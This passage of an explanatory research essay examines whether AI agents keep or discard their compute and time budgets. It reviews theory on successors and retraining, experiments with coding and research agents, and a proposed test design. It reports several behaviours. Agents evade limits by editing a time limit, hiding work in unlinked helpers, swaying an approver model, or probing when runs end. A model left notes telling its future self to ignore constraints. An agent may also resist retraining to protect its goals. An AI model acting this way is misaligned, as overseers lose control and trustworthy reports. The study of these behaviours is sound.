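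Trust also depends on what the operator can see and whom it holds responsible. A planner could protect its own record by giving the extra search to a helper the operator couldn't link to it. If the operator judged every successor and helper by a shared record, the planner would have a reason to make them all keep the limit too. Even then, the planner would be keeping the small budget to get a larger one, so it would approve a successor without the limit once gaining more trust no longer helped it.

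### A successor may want something else

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI systems capable of improving themselves would often have good reason not to. He says a more capable system threatens the weaker one that made it, just as it threatens people. The two systems may want different things, and the stronger one is more likely to get its way.

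Training doesn't reliably produce the goal it rewards. Salib imagines a machine that was rewarded for making paper clips and came to value bending metal, because that was how it made them. It trains a stronger successor with the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but it doesn't share the original machine's goal, so the original machine would consider it a failure. The machine can copy the program that calculates the rewards but not its own goal, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters it doesn't know how to interpret. Making an exact copy of itself would avoid this problem, but if the machine values only the metal it bends itself, a copy with the same kind of goal would be a rival.

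Training can go wrong this way in practice. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

According to Salib, whether an agent refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version might have different goals, and aligning an improved version with its own goals.

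| Order of the abilities | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the risk first, then the others in either order | Waits until it can both improve itself and pass on its goals |
| Improving, recognizing the risk, aligning | Improves itself for a while, then pauses |
| Improving, aligning, recognizing the risk | Improves itself without pausing |
| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

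He thinks an agent will most likely learn to recognize the risk first, then to improve itself, then to align a successor. An agent can understand that its successor might have other goals without being able to do advanced research in machine learning. There are probably many more ways to make a system more capable than ways to do so while preserving its goals. Even in this order, the agent holds back only until it learns how to align a successor.

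This gives an agent a reason to avoid being retrained and to be careful about building a stronger helper. In the earlier route planner example, at one point per unit, removing the cap is not worth the risk if it has more than about a 4.6 percent chance of leaving the planner worthless by its own standards. If removing the cap required retraining, the planner might well put the risk higher than that.

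The argument mostly doesn't apply to giving the same agent more thinking time. Deleting the counter doesn't involve any training, and the planner still maximizes V(n) afterwards. A language model given more tokens keeps the same parameters. Salib calls a system speeding up only its own hardware "relatively limited and low-risk". He adds that this could require many visible steps, perhaps even building a chip factory, so people might notice and stop it. Changing the number in a budget file doesn't require new hardware, so people may be less likely to notice it.

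He does think speed alone could change what a system cares about. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would face different opportunity costs from the person it copied and would have trouble dealing with a slow world. An agent's priorities might also change if it had much longer to reconsider them. This risk gives the agent a reason to keep a time limit, but a weaker one than it has to avoid retraining, because it can lengthen its runs gradually and see whether its choices change.

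### Growth that makes learning harder

A successor with the right goals could still be a worse learner. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, describes a tension between what an agent looks for when it chooses changes to itself and what it needs to keep learning.

An agent that keeps moving to more flexible models can lose its guarantee of doing well on new cases. For example, a program might use a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. A polynomial of higher degree can always fit the existing points at least as well, so the program needs a limit on the degree that suits the amount of data.

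The paper proposes that the program accept a change only if it passes two tests. The program's error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required improvement, and the new model must belong to a family of limited capacity chosen beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. For example, with a starting error of 30 percent, a lowest achievable error of 10 percent within the family, and a τ of one percentage point, the program accepts at most 20 changes.

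An agent that cares about its long-run performance has a reason to keep a limit on its capacity even when removing it would raise its next score. An agent that looks only at the next score has an incentive to remove the limit, and the paper acknowledges that it may face "pressure to weaken the very constraint that certifies learnability". The result gives designers a reason to impose a capacity limit, but the agent won't necessarily keep it. The rule that imposes the limit therefore needs its own protection, for example by making it impossible to edit, enforcing it from outside, or requiring that any change to it preserve the limit.

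*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same tension to human correction. If an agent's capacity grows without limit, what it learned from a finite amount of feedback may no longer carry over to new situations. An agent that learned from feedback to respect its budget could then stop respecting it in those situations.

The results in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* don't support a limit on running time, because they deal with how much data a learner needs. Moving a learner to a faster ordinary computer doesn't make a learnable problem unlearnable, and the amount of data it needs stays the same up to a constant factor. But reducing its memory to a small fixed amount can make the problem unlearnable.

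One of the results comes closer to a compute budget. Suppose a program learns from m examples by adjusting its parameters in many steps, and let M be the sum of the step sizes. Under certain conditions, the expected gap between its error on those examples and its error on new ones is at most a constant times

M e^(βM) / m,

where β depends on how sharply the error can curve as the parameters change. A self-training agent could keep a limit on M to hold this gap down. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the gap, and the agent could satisfy the limit by taking a very large number of tiny steps, which would use a lot of computation.

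### Tasks that end

The arguments so far assume that the agent would otherwise want more computation. K. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many useful AI systems need not want it. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described such systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". Drexler (2019), which has the same title, uses translation as an example. The system takes in one text and produces another, which completes the task. It could draw on very broad knowledge of the world and still have no plans for the future.

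Drexler thinks that optimizing a system harder for a bounded task tightens the constraints on its behaviour, though people often assume it loosens them. If developers optimize a translation system for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only for translating. Such components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". A delivery-route planner also has a bounded task, so it might seem to have no use for a bigger budget.

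But an agent with a bounded task may still benefit from unlimited effort, because more effort can keep raising its chance of success. Salib mentions an AI that has to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to recheck its work, because each check slightly reduces the chance that it missed a speck. The route planner could do the same. Suppose the operator wants just one route shorter than 100 kilometres, and a search of n units finds one with probability 1 − 2^(−n/10). Every additional unit raises the chance of success, which is 75 percent after 20 units, 98.4 percent after 60 and 99.9 percent after 100.

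Drexler's example avoids this because its objective includes efficiency. If success is worth 100 points and each unit used subtracts one point, the planner stops at 27.9 units. If each unit subtracts a tenth of a point, it stops at about 61, and with no penalty it never stops. Any such penalty in the planner's objective can be reflectively stable, but it need not make the planner stop at the operator's 20 units.

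Drexler expects the pressure for efficiency to come from the development process, so the finished system's objective need not penalize computation. The system may be built to waste little, but it might not choose an equally frugal successor. In his scheme it never has to choose, because a separate development system builds and upgrades the services. That development system then chooses the budget. If its score depends only on the quality of its route planners' results, it has reason to build planners that run for longer than 20 units. To prevent this, the operator would have to include the planners' computation in the score too.

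## How language-model agents treat budgets

The route planner keeps or drops its cap for reasons that anyone can find in its formula. A language-model agent has no such formula, so researchers have to infer its attitude to a budget from its behaviour. They have seen four kinds of behaviour, none of which alone shows that an agent has considered and rejected its budget. Some agents ignore a budget, but they may never have considered it. Some accept more when someone offers it, which only takes what the operator allows. Others stop with much of the budget unused, so it wasn't binding. Agents have also edited a time limit, but they may not have known that anyone wanted it to stay. Some overruns, like those caused by the race conditions in Khan's catalog, come from faulty counting and don't show what the agent would prefer.

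### A counter that no agent mentioned

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a 2026 experiment with GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. Ramp sells companies tools for controlling their spending, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that agents can't control their own spending. The agent worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from software projects, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. The harness was deliberately minimal and gave the agent only a command line.

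The researchers first added a running count of tokens used and tokens left to the agent's prompt, with a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent ever mentioned the budget. Token use, the number of turns and the success rate also stayed about the same. An agent can take the count into account without mentioning it, so the unchanged token use is better evidence of inattention than the silence is.

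Next, the researchers told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, and again saw no change. They also gave it a tool for requesting a larger budget, which it never used in more than 5,000 turns.

The agents presumably didn't use the tool because they didn't want more tokens, didn't expect to run out or hadn't noticed the tool, but the result doesn't show which. Ramp Labs suggests that training gives models no reason to keep track of their own resource use. This fits Lamb and colleagues' finding that agents kept to their budgets more often once training rewarded them for it.

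Agents may also fail to see that they are about to run out of budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget limit, then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. They tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching for information, software repair and a simulated warehouse. In all twenty combinations, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that went on to fail, the models predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. If the agents in the Ramp Labs experiment were equally optimistic, many would have reached their limit without seeing a reason to ask for more.

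The estimates were still useful. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs that the model had labeled impossible, they saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used on failed runs, and the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. So a model may be able to provide useful information about its budget when asked, even if it doesn't use that information unprompted.

### Token limits in the prompt

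*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that models exceed tight budgets. In one example, GPT-4o-mini solved a word problem about the hours someone spends on after-work activities. The model used 258 tokens when told to think step by step, 86 when also told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when that limit was lowered to 10.

Han and colleagues use the term "token elasticity" for their finding that, below a certain point, a tighter budget makes the answer longer. Their explanation is that the model fails to meet the limit and goes back to reasoning at length. They also had models estimate a reasonable budget for each question before answering it, which cut token use by 67 percent on average and lowered accuracy by less than 3 percent. A budget in the prompt can therefore save a lot of computation even if the model treats it only as a hint.

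*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern in two newer models. When the prompt asked Qwen3-8B for 256 tokens of reasoning, it used 433 on average and exceeded the budget on 82.5 percent of problems. It used 667 when asked for 512, and 735 when asked for 1,024. A larger Qwen3 model also exceeded the smallest budget and left almost half of the largest unused. A tighter budget still shortened the reasoning, unlike in the example from Han and colleagues, but the length seemed to depend more on what each problem required than on the number in the prompt.

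For programming problems, *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise reports that an explicit token budget in the prompt doesn't reliably hold a model to its limit. Ending the reasoning from outside and making the model answer gave more direct control, and several models then solved more problems than they did with no separate limit on reasoning. The reasoning and the answer shared an allowance of 32,000 tokens, so a model that reasoned for too long had little left for the answer. A model that understood this would have had a good reason to keep the limit on its reasoning.

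### Taking more when the agent has to choose

The coding agent never requested more tokens, so Ramp Labs required it to choose, at 50,000 tokens, between increasing its budget to continue and ending the run. In one version, an increase was the default, and the agent had to enter "deny" to stop. It accepted the increase in 97 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent when the prompt presented the options neutrally.

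An agent that cares only about solving the task has an obvious reason to continue, since stopping means failure and extra tokens carry no penalty. The 21 percent who stopped are therefore harder to explain than the 79 percent who continued. An agent with a stable preference for more computation should have continued about as often under either wording, and one that reliably kept to the original limit should have stopped under both. The difference of 18 percentage points suggests that the wording determined much of the result. Ramp Labs also noticed that the agent's stated reasons followed the framing of the prompt more closely than the state of the code.

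The agent also broke no rule by taking the increase. The operator had let it decide at 50,000 tokens whether to do so, so the figure was closer to a checkpoint than a cap.

Ramp Labs suspected that the agent was judging its own work too leniently, so it had a separate model decide whether to approve more budget. This approver received the task, the number of tokens used, the files the agent had changed, and the tests and commands it had run, but not the agent's assessment of its own progress. Approving more budget scored 1 point if the agent went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while refusing always scored half a point. The approver therefore did best by approving whenever it estimated the chance of success to be above one half.

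The researchers tested six models on 100 runs that had reached the limit. Half would have succeeded with more budget, so an approver that always gave the same answer would be right 50 percent of the time. In some versions the approver was also told that about half of such runs succeed, or was given a short recommendation, right or wrong, from "a colleague". The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

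| Approver | Information about the run only | With the general success rate | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 52 | 98 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 56 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 60 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 62 | 64 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 61 | 90 | 34 |

On 100 runs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 about 95 percent of the time. Given information about the run alone, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly scored above that range. When given each task's own probability of success, all six models were right every time, so their earlier errors did not come from the arithmetic.

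Ramp Labs' accuracy figures for the two halves of the test imply that four of the six approved more budget between 53 and 59 percent of the time, not in almost every case, as Ramp Labs writes. Their main weakness was that they could hardly tell promising runs from hopeless ones.

The effect of advice matters more for whether a budget holds. Five of the six models mostly followed the colleague's recommendation, even when it was wrong. If the coding agent could write that recommendation itself, or get another agent to write it, it could probably obtain most of the extensions it wanted without changing its code or harness. Demski's warning about agents that get round a safeguard by manipulating people applies equally when the safeguard is another model. Ramp Labs concludes that spending controls should be outside the agent and be based on evidence, and its results suggest that the approver also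 needs protection from the agent's influence.

### Stopping with budget to spare

Agents with days to work often leave much of their budget unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for experiments. The agents could check their money, computing budget and remaining time at any point and, according to their logs, often did. The instructions encouraged them to use what was left.

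Both agents finished with more than half of the money for model calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had rejected the paper. The human authors who had worked on the same questions also rejected both papers. Unlike the agents in the Ramp Labs experiment, these agents looked at their budgets, but they still didn't use them well. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had a poor sense of how much they could do in an hour. An agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, which no person could do.

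In a repeat of one of the experiments using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The harness in this run restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so the difference from the original experiment may be due to the harness as much as the model.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) had already found impatience and poor time management in research agents. Its main test agent, based on GPT-5, had 12 hours and $10 per run to improve on the methods in five machine-learning projects. The agent tended to settle on the first approach that ran and keep patching it. It also started expensive experiments before checking that the code worked, or left too little time for the final evaluation. In another run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that a log file had stopped changing, but assumed the computer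 was slow to write to it. The experiment had in fact crashed, and the agent was still waiting about eight hours later. A few agents also wrote about taking risks to meet the time limit, like the driver in Pardo and colleagues' example who overtakes when time is short.

The agents' results generally stopped improving after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agents did no better. They had little to gain from a larger budget, which may be why they did not seek one. Agents that can make good use of more time would have a stronger reason to seek it. Liu and colleagues found that other systems kept improving, though more slowly, up to 100 million tokens, so the behavior of these research agents is weak evidence about what more capable ones would do.

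Telling an agent to continue doesn't always help. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents trying to speed up a program for graphics processors repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue and several restarts. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) had more success restarting agents that quit before using their budgets.

### Working for a set time

An instruction to work for exactly one hour tests both whether an agent stops too early and whether it overruns. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the longest requested time for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Agents could keep working past the stated time until a hidden cut-off at twice the task's longest requested time.

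| Agent | Within 5% of the stated time | Stopped earlier | Stopped later | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, so it overran short time budgets and stopped well before long ones ran out. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the models' harnesses, and the difference between the models persisted. It therefore comes mainly from the models, although both companies' harnesses let an agent check the time.

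An agent can also miss a deadline it is trying to meet. Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer one difficult question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking a clock, said it wanted to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. A language model has no internal clock and can only work out the time from what it reads, so a deadline has little effect on it during long, uninterrupted thinking.

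An agent can stop on time without having worked the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs that Astra had finished on time, excluding simple questions. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish the task and then issued a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 24, it spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work. More work often wouldn't have raised the score, since on nearly two thirds of the tasks, agents scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest. Exceptions included a computer-use task on which Fable 5.1 scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for an hour.

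An agent that sleeps through its last half hour leaves part of its budget unused, like the route planner that stops at 17.9 units under a cap of 20, but it also waits so that it appears to finish on time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent is evading its monitors, but they see a risk in agents becoming good at managing time. They cite an investigation of agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, that used an outside "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end. An agent needs this information to finish its work before a cut-off, but could also use it to try to avoid the cut-off.

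Their agents usually overestimated how long a task would take. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Lin and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked other models to estimate how much of a budget they still needed. The two experiments used different models, tasks and questions, so neither result supports a general rule about whether agents overestimate or underestimate their needs.

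### The AI Scientist and its time limit

The best-known case of an agent altering a limit is from 2024 and involves The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that used language models to devise, program and run machine-learning experiments and write papers about the results. According to its developers, when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily" instead of making the experiments faster. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* quotes this and presents it as an AI deliberately removing a restriction on its computing resources, in line with predictions like Omohundro's.

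A reader of the post then studied the code that Sakana AI had released. At this stage of its work, the system's task was to edit a script called experiment.py, which a separate program ran after each edit. In the released version, the separate program also enforces the time limit, and the system apparently can't change that program. But the code in the developers' screenshot of the incident looks like the timing code in experiment.py, so the limit was probably in the file that the developers had asked the system to edit. The reader also found no instruction in the released prompts to leave the time limit alone.

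This reading is uncertain because the screenshot doesn't match any of the released logs and seems to show an earlier version of the code. If it is right, the workflow notified the system that an experiment had run out of time and prompted it for a fix, and the system changed a number in the file it was working on. In that case, it didn't break out of its harness or tamper with a limit it knew was off-limits.

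Another reader compared the system to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by increasing its time limit, without understanding what the test is for. The reader added that the reason for the change may not matter much in practice, because the original limit no longer holds either way. An operator who wants a time limit to hold should therefore keep it out of files that the agent edits. However, the case is weak evidence about an agent's attitude to budgets, because the system may not have known that the number was a budget.

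### Changing a preference after examining it

In early tests that mainly compared GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4, Lucassen and colleagues checked separately whether models re-examine their plans at the right time and whether they keep preferences they have examined.

In the test with quadratic equations, a model's written reasoning was cut off at various points, and the model was asked whether it should change its method. A model that reconsiders at the right time should answer yes just before it switches to the quadratic formula. GPT-4 answered yes more often shortly before the switch, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

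The result has weaknesses. Answers varied substantially with the wording of the question, and the researchers had to choose one wording arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but both printed examples can be. One of them, 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, factors into 2(x − 3)(x − 13) = 0. GPT-3.5-turbo had already solved that equation correctly when it recommended trying another method.

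Another test gave the models three gambles that paid 50, 100 and 150 points on average, and they had to find the best one by trying them. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the three versions of GPT-4 was consistently better than the others, so the test showed no clear trend with scale.

To test preferences, the researchers had the models choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers card A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked about a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question, but GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes did not.

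Lucassen and colleagues describe preferences as becoming less stable with scale, in the sense that GPT-4 was more likely to change a preference after examining it, although its preferences were more consistent to begin with. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 would also drop a habit of keeping to a budget, because a cycle in its preferences is a mistake by its own standards and a budget need not be.

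OpenAI later disclosed that a model in training had left notes telling its future self to disregard its usual constraints (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This incident concerns successors but not budgets.

### What a direct test would need

To test whether an agent would keep a budget after reflecting on it, researchers would need to give the agent a budget that limits its work, a way to change the budget that the agent knows about and is allowed to use, and a choice about successors.

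Researchers could check that the budget binds by running the same tasks with a larger one. If a coding agent solves 40 of 100 tasks with 50,000 tokens each and 60 with 100,000, the larger budget is worth something. Many of the tasks in *AgentTime* would fail this check, because extra time didn't raise the score. Agents are poor at forecasting what they need, so the researchers should also tell the agent both results. They should then ask it to state its limit and what a higher one would achieve. Otherwise, an agent that kept its budget might not have noticed it.

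The agent would then get a settings file containing its own limit, with explicit permission to change it. If the operator forbids changes, an agent that leaves the limit alone may only be following an instruction. If the operator says nothing, an edit is as hard to interpret as the one by The AI Scientist. But an operator who permits any change has partly given up the limit, so the prompt could say that the operator would prefer a limit of 50,000 tokens, perhaps to look at the work before it goes further, and leave the decision to the agent. In other runs, the prompt could state the price of tokens. An agent that kept to the limit only because it took the limit as a sign that tokens were expensive should stop doing so when it learns that the price is low.

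For the choice about successors, the researchers could offer the agent a replacement with the same limit in one session and an otherwise identical replacement without it in another. If the agent understands the offers, its answers correspond closely to the definitions of reflective consistency and stability.

| Approves a successor with the limit | Approves a successor without it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
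| Yes | No | The limit is reflectively stable |
| Yes | Yes | The limit is reflectively consistent but not stable |
| No | Yes | The limit is neither |
| No | No | The agent may object to any successor, for reasons like Salib's |

The approved successor should actually do the remaining tasks, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it would do. If an agent approves both successors, the researchers can make it choose between them and find the smallest advantage for which it gives up the limit.

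The wording needs care because changing the default moved the result by 18 percentage points in the Ramp Labs experiment. Neither option should be the default, and the order should vary. To study a related question, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) separately varies whether a coding agent has an enforced token budget and whether it knows about the budget, and includes a placebo. A test about successors could also include a placebo, such as a setting that has no effect on computation. If agents changed that setting as often as the token limit, their changes to the limit would probably reflect a general tendency to edit settings.

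The researchers should also include a helper whose tokens don't count towards the limit. An agent could keep its own limit at 50,000 tokens, approve only successors with the same limit, and still give most of the work to the helper.
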